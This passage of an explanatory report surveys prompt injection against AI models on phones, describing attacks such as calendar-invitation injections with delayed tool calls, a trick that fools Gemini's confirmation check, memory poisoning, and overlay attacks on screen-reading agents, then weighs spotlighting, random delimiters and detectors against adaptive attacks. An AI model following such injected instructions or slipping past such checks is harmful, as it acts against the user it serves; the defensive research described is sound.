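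The pattern persists in newer models. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested injections designed to change how models rank documents by relevance. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models were usually easier to manipulate. However, one kind of attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Another succeeded against it 75% of the time, but only 3% of the time against the next size up.

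A more capable model is better at carrying out an injected instruction, but it may also be better at recognising that the instruction doesn't belong to its task, which would explain these results. Which ability matters more seems to depend on the model's training and on the attack. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), injections succeeded 47.0% of the time against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 27.1% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion. The models are too similar in size for size to explain that gap. *RIPA* found that two models in this size range resisted commands to override their instructions but were fully vulnerable to injections that imitated the structure of a prompt.

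*Readable Before Actionable* does not show how compressing a model's weights (quantisation) affects prompt injection. It used 4-bit weights only for its 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that the model would fit on a single graphics card. That model's rate was 42.5%, slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's, but the two differ in size as well as precision. A fair test would try the same injections on one model at both 16 bits and 4 bits per weight.

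Pasquini and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested a trigger made for one Mistral model on five versions that other people had trained further. It remained more effective than the best handwritten trigger on all five, so a trigger can survive some changes to the weights. Quantisation changes weights differently, but a phone maker shouldn't assume it would break an existing trigger.

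Small models have one clear disadvantage regardless of how readily they follow instructions, which is that searching for an attack on them takes less compute. Each round of the search runs the model many times, and each run is far less work with 3 billion parameters than with a trillion.

### How long the repairs took

RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections 160 days later, in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. The next section describes an attack that reached Google's assistant through notifications. Google learned of that attack on 17 August 2025 and confirmed 89 days later, on 14 November, that it had fixed the problem on its servers.

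The two periods measure slightly different things, so they don't establish that cloud systems are quicker to repair. Apple's ends when the update became available, and Apple may have finished the work earlier and held it for a scheduled update. Google's ends when the company confirmed the fix, which may have been in place for some time. A company can, however, change its own servers without waiting for anyone to install an update, while an iPhone with an older system stays vulnerable.

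The problems also differed. Apple had to stop an attack that combined an optimised trigger with reversed text, while Google had to deal with notifications that could lead an assistant to act. The two companies may have judged the urgency differently, and one may have made a narrower repair. One case from each company is not enough to separate these explanations from the effect of running the model on the phone. Separating them would require many cases of similar severity, with the dates when each repair was ready and when it reached most users.

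It's also unclear exactly what Apple repaired. AppleInsider notes that Apple hasn't publicly described its changes, and The Register received no answer to its questions. heise reports that Apple also changed its Private Cloud Compute servers, but RSAC mentions only the operating systems. Efstathopoulos told The Register that the update prevents the attack RSAC developed, and described prompt injection in general as "a cat and mouse problem". Blocking the control character would stop RSAC's offensive sentences from appearing the right way round, but the model would be just as likely to follow a trigger. RSAC hasn't published a success rate for new triggers against the repaired system.

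## From an injected message to an action on the phone

In RSAC's main test, a successful attack put an unwanted sentence on the screen and went no further. An injection can do more harm when the model has tools. The attack then has three steps:

1. A stranger's text enters the context, for example when the assistant reads out new messages or looks up tomorrow's appointments.
2. The text changes the model's next tool call.
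3. Ordinary software carries out the call, which may affect another app, send data over the internet or operate a device in the user's home.

### The wrong action or the wrong details

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for app developers, names two ways in which an injection can change a tool call. In data poisoning, the assistant performs the action the user asked for, but the attacker influences its parameters, which are the details the tool requires. For example, the user asks the assistant to message their mother, and injected text changes the recipient to the attacker. (Elsewhere, "data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data.)

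In action poisoning, the attacker influences which action the assistant performs. The user might ask for a summary of an email, but the assistant instead opens a web page whose address contains the email's text. Opening the page sends that address to the server, so an attacker who runs the server can read the email in its logs. Data poisoning may be harder to notice, because the user expects a message to go out and only the recipient is wrong.

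Apple illustrates the risks with an invented app for tea drinkers. To plan a party, the app's assistant reads the user's calendar and friends' posts. Apple treats both as untrusted, since anyone can send an invitation and a friend can post anything. An attacker could use the assistant's tools to spend the user's money on tea, leak private information in a public post or delete photos. Even the tool that sets a brewing timer could be misused if it accepts a label, because an injection could write more instructions there for a later attack.

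*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an injection needs to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. On a phone, the private data might be the user's messages and photos, and the untrusted content might be a text from an unknown number. The assistant could send the data out by opening a web page or sending a message. An assistant that can't send data out can't pass on the user's email, but it can still delete their photos. Apple therefore widens the third part to include any action with side effects.

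### Calendar invitations and delayed tool calls

A calendar invitation could once make Google's assistant open the windows of a flat. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini on the web, Gemini's mobile app and Google Assistant, all of which relied on models in Google's cloud. For most of the attacks, they needed only the victim's email address and an invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, an invitation from a stranger can appear in the calendar before the victim accepts it.

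Google had divided the assistant into a central model, the orchestrator, and agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. The orchestrator planned each task and passed jobs to the agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's context stayed private. These rules should have kept calendar text away from the home controls, but the injected instructions were in an event title, and the calendar agent had to give the orchestrator the titles of the user's events.

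Google also had protections that stopped an injection from starting an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers got around them with a delayed tool call, a technique first published by the security researcher Johann Rehberger:

1. The user asks about the week's events, and the calendar agent returns their titles to the orchestrator.
2. One title contains an instruction to do nothing for now, but to use a certain tool when the user next says something common, such as "thanks".
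3. The assistant reads out the events as usual.
4. The user says "thanks", and the orchestrator calls the tool.

The tool call now follows a user message instead of a calendar search, which presumably made it look more legitimate. The instructions stay in the calendar event, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that they can take effect only when the assistant retrieves the event, and that even then they may not work.

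In tests on their own accounts, Nassi and colleagues got the assistant to read out abuse, recommend an investment, delete an appointment, and switch on lights and a boiler. On Android phones, it could also open other apps. It joined a Zoom meeting with the camera on and opened web pages that revealed the phone's rough location, started a download or sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. A similar attack by email leaked the subject of another email.

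The researchers describe 14 attacks, but they did not test all of them in the same way. For disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by others. They also argued that an attacker could extend the email theft into a worm that sends itself to the victim's contacts, but they didn't build one.

They rated the risk of each attack by combining its impact with its likelihood. The impact was the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. The likelihood was an average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks:

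likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) ÷ 6

Most of the attacks scored (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often the model follows the injected instructions, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to try. The rating would drop to "likely" if any one score fell by a point. For example, if the user had to make a less common request, such as asking about recent documents, the last score would fall to 1 and the average to 2.33.

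| Risk | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm |
| Very high | stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | abusive speech, switching on the boiler or the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | spam, deleting events, starting a download |
| Low | disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats they list do, or 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, because they carried it out through both the calendar and email. That would make it 11 out of 15, or 73%. The "high" category is also very broad, since it includes switching on a light.

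The researchers predicted that the defences they recommended would make all these attacks "unlikely". They thought an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics chips and perhaps months of work to get past them. In June 2025, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections. Less than two months later, one of the three researchers, Or Yair, reported a way around Google's new defences, using ordinary sentences that he found by trial and error. This doesn't disprove the prediction, because Google's defences weren't exactly the ones the team had recommended.

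### A question the user couldn't hear

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, published *Gemini's Secret Affair* in June 2026. It describes the new attack, which starts with a notification. Gemini's voice assistant on Android can read out notifications, and Yair found that text in them could act as instructions. Anyone who can make a notification appear on the phone, whether by SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or Instagram, can therefore put text into the assistant's context. The attack doesn't require a malicious app on the phone.

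Even without tools, such a message can change what the assistant tells the user. In one demonstration, the assistant announced a fake message from the user's manager asking for research documents. The attacker doesn't need to know the manager's name, because they can instruct Gemini to use the name of a real sender from the other notifications. A driver who hears the message can't easily look at the phone to check it.

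Using tools was harder, because Google had blocked delayed tool calls. Yair tried hiding an instruction to open a window after the user's next "yes" or "thanks", but Gemini refused every time. It did open the window if it had first asked whether the user wanted this and the user had said yes. Yair inferred from Gemini's responses, without seeing Google's code, that a security check was comparing the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission.

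Such a check works only if the user has understood the question. Yair's technique, which he calls Fake Context Alignment, puts two questions in the same output so that a single "yes" seems to answer both:

| Version | What the user hears | What the check can also read |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated | a phrase in Chinese, then an English question about whether that was all the user needed | the Chinese phrase asks whether to open the window |
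| Muted | an apology for an error and a question about whether the user is still there | a link on the screen asks whether to open the window, but the assistant doesn't read it aloud |

A user who doesn't know Chinese may mistake the first phrase for a glitch. The muted version worked because Gemini's voice skipped the text of clickable links. Yair then combined the two by putting the Chinese question inside a muted link, so the user heard only ordinary English. In every version, the user does say yes, but is answering a different question.

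With this method, Yair could again control windows, lights and a boiler, and open web pages. To start a Zoom call, he also had to get past a new check on links. Gemini refused to open addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service didn't list as safe, but it followed a redirect from a listed address to a link that opened Zoom. In the demonstration, Yair set up the test phone to connect to his own server when it opened SafeBreach's address, so the real website never redirected anyone.

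He also achieved memory poisoning, in which an injection makes an assistant save information that it will use in later conversations. Gemini silently asked whether it should remember the user's name as "Danny", and saved the name when the user said yes to something else. A wrong name does little harm, but the same method might save an instruction to keep recommending a certain investment, an example from Nassi and colleagues. They had not managed to poison the memory with their calendar attack, though they cite an earlier blog post describing successful memory poisoning in Gemini's web version.

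A poisoned memory lasts longer than a poisoned calendar entry because the assistant doesn't have to retrieve the attacker's message again. Gemini's memory is also tied to the user's account, so something saved through a phone notification can affect Gemini on a tablet or smart speaker. Yair also made Gemini schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. If one of those messages came from the attacker, the task could bring new instructions into the context without any request from the user.

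All of this concerns a cloud model that acts on a phone, so it doesn't show how an on-device model would respond. SafeBreach published demonstrations but no success rate, and it is unclear how many attempts each one took. The Hacker News reports that there is no evidence that anyone has used the technique against real victims. Google's fix was an improved classifier that detects injections, and SafeBreach doesn't mention a change to the check that Yair had fooled.

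### Agents that read the screen

The attacks on Gemini used tools that developers had built for it. Some agents instead operate apps as a person would, by reading the screen and tapping on it, so they can use apps that offer no tools at all. They work in a loop:

1. The agent captures the screen, either as a picture or as a view hierarchy, which is Android's own list of the buttons, text and other elements on display.
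2. A model reads the result and chooses an action, such as tapping at a certain position.
3. Software makes the tap.
4. The agent captures the new screen and continues until the task is done.

Any text on the screen can therefore enter the context, whoever wrote it. The screen may also change during the short delay between capturing it and tapping it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, tested both weaknesses. Their attacker controls a harmless-looking app on the victim's phone, which may also have permission to draw over other apps. This is much more access than someone who can only send a message. The team tried 11 kinds of attack on nine agents. Five were frameworks that rely on a connected computer, and four were commercial assistants that the researchers kept anonymous. The average agent was vulnerable to 6.3 of the 11 attacks. These are the results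 for three of them, with ten attempts per agent:

| What the malicious app did | Five frameworks | Four commercial assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed instructions over the current app | 2 to 10 successes | 8 successes against one, none against three |
| Placed an invisible window over a button | 10 successes against each | 10 successes against two, none against two |
| Opened a pop-up just before the tap | 10 successes against each | 10 successes against two, none against two |

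Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that every agent failed against invisible windows and pop-ups, but their results show that seven of nine failed against each. One commercial assistant resisted both.

Only the displayed instructions are a prompt injection. With an invisible window or a pop-up, the tap lands on the attacker's window even if the model chooses the right button. The pop-ups in this test looked like notifications and appeared a few milliseconds before the tap. A notification can therefore interfere with an agent either by containing text that the model follows or by covering the spot the agent is about to tap.

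An attack's success also depends on how the agent reads the screen. One commercial assistant followed an attacker's displayed instructions in eight of ten attempts when it used screenshots, but never when it used the view hierarchy, which didn't include the attacker's text. Tampering with the view hierarchy disrupted the assistant nine times when it used the hierarchy and twice when it used screenshots.

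The researchers then improved one framework, partly by making it check the screen again before each tap. Attacks using invisible windows and pop-ups had always succeeded before the change, but none did afterward. Displayed instructions still worked in two of ten attempts. It is harder for software to check whether the model has a good reason to tap a button than whether the button has moved.

Wu and colleagues also combined several attacks in one demonstration. A user asks the agent to transfer money, and an invisible window redirects the agent's tap from the banking app to a fake page. Text on that page then gets the agent to fill in a bank card password from its memory. The demonstration assumes the password is already in the agent's memory.

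### Attacks that adapt to the agent

An attacker who can't install an app can still write a message, a post or a product description that an agent might read. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks with 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. The user's request was always harmless, but an email, web page, post, file or tool result contained the attacker's instructions. When the six agents encountered these instructions, they carried them out at least partly in 40.4% to 66.9% of runs.

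MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, had the lowest rate, but it never reached the injected instructions in 53 of the 142 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and failed to reach them in only 12. Across all the tasks, Gemini followed the instructions in 61% and MAI-UI-8B in 25%, so part of the small model's apparent safety came from failing to reach them. A warning in the developer instructions that such content was untrusted reduced one model's rate from 51.6% to 37.0%, but the number of tasks in which it resisted the attack without finishing the user's task rose from 2 to 20.

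Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileProbe*, published in November, built a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each agent instead of giving every agent the same ones. It contains 83 attacks in 12 apps. In 44 of them the attacker writes text that appears in an ordinary app, and in 39 a tampered app displays a fake dialog box. The test works as follows:

1. The agent does the task without any attack, while the software records its route through the apps.
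2. The software finds the screens on that route where an outsider could have placed text or a dialog.
3. A language model picks the most promising screen, usually one where the agent is about to do something important.
4. Another model writes several attacks to suit that screen.
5. The software tries them on the agent, and a model rewrites the best ones based on what the agent did. This continues until an attack succeeds or the budget of 15 runs out.

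For comparison, the researchers put attacks from older benchmarks on the same screens, changing only details such as names:

| Agent | Older attacks | Adaptive attacks | Adaptive attacks, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 85.1% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a small model that locates buttons | 8.0% | 86.3% | 78.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model designed to run on devices | 34.5% | 85.1% | 78.8% |

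The small model looked about five times as vulnerable as Gemini to the older attacks, but the difference disappeared with adaptive attacks, which were written for the situation being tested. A large cloud model may still be better at resisting attacks written for other situations.

These percentages don't mean that a stranger's first message has an 85% chance of working, because the software had monitored each agent's actions and reasoning on the exact task beforehand and could try again after a failure. A real attacker could rehearse on their own phone with the same assistant, but would have to guess the victim's request. The definition of success also varied. For a fake dialog, the agent only had to tap "Accept". For text, the software checked the result, such as whether private information had gone to the attacker, but in about a third of the 83 attacks the goal was only to prevent the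 user's task from being completed.

Jin and colleagues left out overlays because they require a special permission, and notifications because the banners disappear quickly and show little text. That makes sense for an agent that looks at the screen periodically. But *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), one of the older benchmarks, cites a demonstration of attacks through malicious notifications. Gemini also has a tool that fetches notifications directly, so Yair's attack didn't depend on a banner being visible at the right moment.

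The type of app seems to matter too. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed injections in user-generated content in 1,111 test cases and found that every agent was vulnerable. At least 30% of the attacks succeeded in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, where posts or product listings fill much of the screen. Attacks succeeded less often in chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, which left less room for injected text. But chat apps are not necessarily safer, since Chen and colleagues found that messages and emails were among the more effective places for an injection, perhaps because a request seems natural there.

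### What a phone adds

Much of this can happen on any device. Yang and colleagues got ChatGPT in a web browser to put a fictitious user's birthday into the address of a web page and open that page. Nassi and colleagues deleted the calendar event through Gemini's web version. An assistant on a laptop has the same basic problem if it combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

A phone's notifications bring together texts, chats, social media and work messages, so an assistant that reads them receives text from more people than one that reads only a work inbox. Anyone who knows the user's number can send messages through some of these channels. Others carry messages from friends and colleagues, so a false message can exploit the user's trust in a real person.

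People also speak to phones while driving or cooking, when they can't look at the screen. The muted version of Yair's attack depends on this, because someone reading the screen could see the second question. A voice assistant turns on the microphone after asking a question, so an attacker can have it ask one and expect a quick "yes".

Links between apps let an assistant on a phone reach functions that its developer never gave it. A deep link is an address that opens a particular page in an app, such as a Zoom meeting or a route on a map. Gemini had no tool for streaming video, but it could open a Zoom link, and Zoom then streamed the video. Links can also leak data without any injection. Wu and colleagues wrote an app that claimed the same type of link as a navigation app, and all four commercial assistants they tested were vulnerable to this kind of forgery. When an assistant tried to open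 a route, the false app could receive the start and destination, which might be the user's home and workplace.

Finally, an assistant may respond while the phone is locked. Apple warns developers about this and advises them to require unlocking for risky actions. Without that rule, someone who picked up a locked phone might be able to trigger such actions without the passcode, by sending the phone a message containing instructions and then asking the assistant to read out new messages. This attack would work only if the assistant reads messages aloud on a locked phone, and SafeBreach's demonstrations don't include it.

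## Delimiters, marks and filters for untrusted text

Most app developers can't change the model their app uses, but they control the text the app sends it. They can mark the part that a stranger wrote, or have a filter check it first and hold back anything suspicious. Both defences are easy to add, but marks help only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted, and most filters are themselves models that an attacker may be able to fool.

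### Three ways to mark a message

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three ways to show a model which text is untrusted. In each, the developer's instructions explain the marks and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The coach's message from earlier would reach the model like this:

| Form of spotlighting | What the model receives |
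|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< Practice has moved to Thursday at six. Reply YES to confirm. >>` |
| Datamarking | `Practice^has^moved^to^Thursday^at^six.^Reply^YES^to^confirm.` |
| Encoding | `UHJhY3RpY2UgaGFzIG1vdmVkIHRvIFRodXJzZGF5IGF0IHNpeC4gUmVwbHkgWUVTIHRvIGNvbmZpcm0u` |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the message, whereas datamarking puts a mark between all the words. The encoding in the last row is base64, which replaces every three characters with four others, so "YES" becomes "WUVT".

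The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier. They wrote 1,000 documents containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed in roughly 50% to 60% of cases when asked to summarise the documents. A warning in the developer's instructions made almost no difference, and adding delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

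These tests counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task. That standard would miss many attacks on a phone assistant, such as the calendar attack on Gemini, in which the assistant finished its task first. Hines and colleagues report the same trends with a looser measure, but the keyword attack was still simple.

It's also unclear why spotlighting works. The obvious explanation is that the marks tell the model who wrote the text, but Hines and colleagues admit that they don't clearly understand the effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a different explanation. In that study, software inserted a mark after every eight characters of an email, which would turn the coach's message into this:

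`Practice^ has mov^ed to Th^ursday a^t six. R^eply YES^ to conf^irm.`

The study found that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, as it does here with "Reply", which is no longer a single token. The model could still summarise the email reasonably well. If so, the marks work partly by making the instruction harder to recognise, and an attacker could look for wording that the model still recognises when it is broken up.

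### Why encoding needs a capable model

A model has to decode a base64 message before summarising it. GPT-4 did this with little loss of accuracy on most tasks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse with encoded text than with plain text and sometimes invented content. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and datamarking for the rest.

That is a problem for on-device models, most of which have only a few billion active parameters. A small model from 2026 may decode better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but a developer would have to test it on the app's own task. A decoding error could change "Thursday at six" to another time in the summary, and the user would have no reason to doubt it.

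Encoding also gives the phone more to process. The coach's message grows from 60 characters to 80, and the number of tokens probably grows by much more. A common word such as "Practice" is usually a single token, but "UHJhY3RpY2Ug" is split into several.

ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is easier for a model to decode than Base64, but applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker who knows that an app uses ROT13 can write the injection in ROT13, and the app will turn it back into plain English. Base64 gives an attacker much less control over the result. For example, the result can't contain spaces.

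### How an attacker forges a delimiter

Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone because an attacker who knows the delimiter can type it. If the coach typed `>>` after "six.", the untrusted message would appear to the model to end there, and "Reply YES to confirm" would appear to come from the developer.

Language models receive instructions and untrusted text in the same input. This weakness has been compared to one in old telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. The tones had their own frequencies, so ordinary conversation rarely interfered with them, but people who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, which language models lack.

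Role markers are special tokens that also have a written form, and they are harder to forge if the app handles that form carefully. Careless software converts it into the real token even when a stranger typed it. Splitting it into ordinary tokens instead prevents the stranger from producing the real marker. But a model may still respond to an imitation, as Neural Exec showed with triggers that contained near-copies of role markers.

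Some apps write the markers as ordinary text instead. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines how this happens in Handlebars, a program that fills in the blanks in a prewritten prompt. Developers also use Handlebars to build web pages, so by default it applies HTML escaping, which replaces certain characters with harmless codes (`<` becomes `&lt;`) so that a stranger's text can't add code to the page. A developer might reasonably expect the same setting to protect a prompt.

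It protects the prompt only if the role markers use characters that HTML escaping changes. The escaping changes angle brackets but leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs alone. Rashidi placed forged markers in documents and measured how often GPT-4o mini dropped its task to output a code word:

| Style of forged marker | Markers that survive escaping | Attacks that worked without escaping | With escaping |
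|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 markers, in angle brackets | none | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags, in angle brackets | none | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 2 markers, in angle or square brackets | a third | 33% | 0% |
| A speaker's role followed by a colon | all | 100% | 100% |
| Headings that start with hash signs | all | about 88% | about 88% |

In the XML test, escaping disabled every forged tag, but the model still followed the instruction three quarters of the time, so an attack can work without a convincing forgery. Across all seven styles tested, including one with no markers, escaping reduced the success rate from 68% to 54% for GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack with or without escaping, so the choice of model mattered much more than the escaping.

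Rashidi sent each finished prompt as one user message, with the developer's instructions inside it. Some software for running local models also combines text this way, but an app that keeps the developer's instructions out of the user message might do better. A developer could also remove the delimiter from any incoming text. Hines and colleagues suggest using a Unicode character as the delimiter, one that ordinary text never contains, so the app can delete every copy without losing anything.

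### Delimiters that an attacker can't guess

Another solution is to choose a new delimiter at random for each request. If there are n equally likely delimiters, an attacker who fits m different guesses into one message has an m/n chance of including the right one. If the delimiter has k characters, each chosen at random from a set of N, then n = Nᵏ. Five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million possible delimiters.

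Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, introduced by Z. Wang and colleagues in 2025, picks from a pool of 84 pairs of separators instead. A single guess has a 1.2% chance of being right, but the pool is public, so an attacker with enough room could include all 84 pairs in one message. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) note that an attacker can also save a separator the model reveals in a reply and use it in later messages until the software picks that pair again.

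The extension generates a new pair of separators for every request. Each separator contains 24 random-looking characters, each with 16 possible values, which gives about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. Even a million guesses would have almost no chance of including the right one. A leaked separator is useless for later requests, but the model still leaked it every time an attack told it to repeat the boundary.

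An attack can succeed without guessing the separator, so the overall chance of success has two parts:

P(success) = P(guess) × P(success | guess) + P(no guess) × P(success | no guess)

Random separators make P(guess) practically zero and P(no guess) practically 1. The overall chance of success is then about P(success | no guess), the chance that the model follows an instruction inside correctly marked text, which only a change in the model's behaviour can reduce.

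Dorzhiev and Liu's results show how high that chance can be. One injection combined urgent language with numbers in place of letters. Against Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), it succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts with the old pool and 38 of 100 with new separators each time. Dorzhiev and Liu detected no leaked separators in these attempts, so the new ones probably helped because of how they looked (each contains the word "BEGIN" or "END") rather than because they were secret. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference small enough to be chance.

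Other injections succeeded much less often. Splitting an instruction into pieces worked in 87% of attempts with the old pool but 13% with the new separators, and many of the 16 injections never worked with either. Generating the new separators takes a few milliseconds at most, so phone makers have little reason not to use them, but the separators stop only attacks that depend on a forged boundary.

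### Screening text with a detector

A detector is a separate program that checks text for injections before the assistant's model reads it. Most detectors are classifiers, small models that score each text, and the app blocks or flags any text that scores above a chosen limit. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) describes its detector, Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Microsoft also offers spotlighting as part of Prompt Shields.

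Lowering the limit catches more injections but also flags more harmless messages. The two are hard to separate because ordinary messages often contain instructions, such as "Reply YES to confirm" in the coach's message. The detector usually receives only the message, so it can't determine whether the user would want the assistant to act on it.

False alarms matter because injections are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless messages. Among a million messages, it would flag 95 of the 100 injections and almost 10,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages would contain an injection. If the app blocked every flagged message, the user would miss thousands of harmless ones, and if it showed a warning each time, the user would soon learn to ignore it.

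Dorzhiev and Liu compared three public detectors:

| Detector | Injections missed, out of 15 | Harmless texts flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | 4 | 0 |
| ProtectAI | 1 | 0 |
| Deepset | 0 | 6 |

Twenty harmless texts are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. A detector that flags one harmless text in ten would still have a 12% chance of flagging none of the 20.

On a phone, the detector also has to run on every notification or web page the assistant might read. One version of Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, which would take up 86 megabytes at 8 bits each. That is small compared with a 3-billion-parameter assistant, but the phone has to keep an extra model in memory and run it in the background. None of these tests measured the delay or battery use on a phone. Running the detector in the cloud would avoid that work, but the phone would have to send private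 messages to a server, even when the assistant itself runs on the device. If the detector stays on the phone, attackers can test messages against it as freely as they can against an on-device assistant.

### Attacks designed to beat the defence

Testing with a fixed set of injections can make a system look much safer than it is, as MobileProbe showed for phone agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attacks adapted to each one. The researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

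They used four methods. One follows gradients, as Neural Exec does, but they found it unreliable and used it against only one defence. Another uses reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to the goal. For the spotlighting and detector tests, they used an automated search and a competition between people. The search works like this:

1. A language model reads some of the earlier attempts, with notes on how each went, and writes new versions.
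2. Software puts each version into content that the agent will read and runs the agent.
3. Another language model scores the result from 1 to 10, so that the search can build on attempts that nearly worked.
4. The software keeps the best attempts, making sure that they vary in length and content, and starts again. It stops after 800 tries.

The tests used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars and other tools. The tests also included prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. In the coach example, the instruction to summarise the message would appear before and after the message.

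According to Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both spotlighting and sandwiching. The 1% comes from spotlighting combined with a model that had extra training against injections, a defence that the next section covers. With an ordinary model, the fixed attack already worked far more often:

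| Defence | User's tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| ProtectAI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
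| Model Armor, Google's detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the "above 95%" claim. The fixed attack never worked against it, with or without a defence, and spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would beat it too, but they didn't run one.

The detector PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and did best against the search with Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many of the user's tasks. Another detector, PromptGuard, hardly interfered with those tasks but did little to stop the search. The injections that got past the detectors often looked like routine office notes, so a detector that blocked every such note would also block many real ones. A typical injection claimed that some harmless-looking step, such as sending a confirmation email, was necessary before the agent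 could finish the user's task.

The spotlighting result also covers less than the name suggests, because Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, the form Hines and colleagues advised against. The search might do worse against datamarking or encoding. But many of the successful injections gave the model a reason to think the extra step was part of the task, rather than trying to forge a boundary. That reason would still be there after the model decoded the text.

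Over 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt but weren't told which defences were in use. They found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. Of the 29 tests that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%.

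Keeping the defence secret doesn't help much either. MELON, another defence in the study, runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the instruction probably came from the content it read. For example, if the assistant sent "YES" to the coach even when asked only to summarise the message, MELON would detect the injection. The search still succeeded in 76% of tests with Llama 3.3 when the attacker didn't know about MELON. When the attacker knew how it worked, the rate rose to 95%, because the injection could include different instructions for the summary run. MELON would also be demanding on a phone, since it runs the model twice.

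### How many tries an attacker needs

These success rates may overstate the risk to an ordinary phone user, because a stranger who sends someone a message usually can't watch how the assistant responds and send 800 revised versions. The researchers say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be.

But most successful attacks needed far fewer than 800 tries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 without a defence, only 14 with either spotlighting or sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. With GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defence and about 74 with spotlighting. These figures leave out the attacks that never succeeded, so they understate the defences' effect, especially for GPT-5 Mini.

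An attacker can also make these tries on their own phone, without involving the victim. But the search used the user's exact request, which the attacker can't learn this way, so an injection that worked 99% of the time in testing would probably work less often on a stranger's phone. Even a much lower success rate would still leave many victims if the attacker sent the same message to a million phones.

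### Results against ordinary attacks

Simple defences can be useful against the many attackers who will reuse an injection they found online instead of designing a new one. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with 56 fixed attacks hidden in the files and program output that an agent reads as it works on a computer. These agents could run any command, so they had more freedom than a phone assistant. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

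To compare defences, the researchers chose 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks in which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran them with five models:

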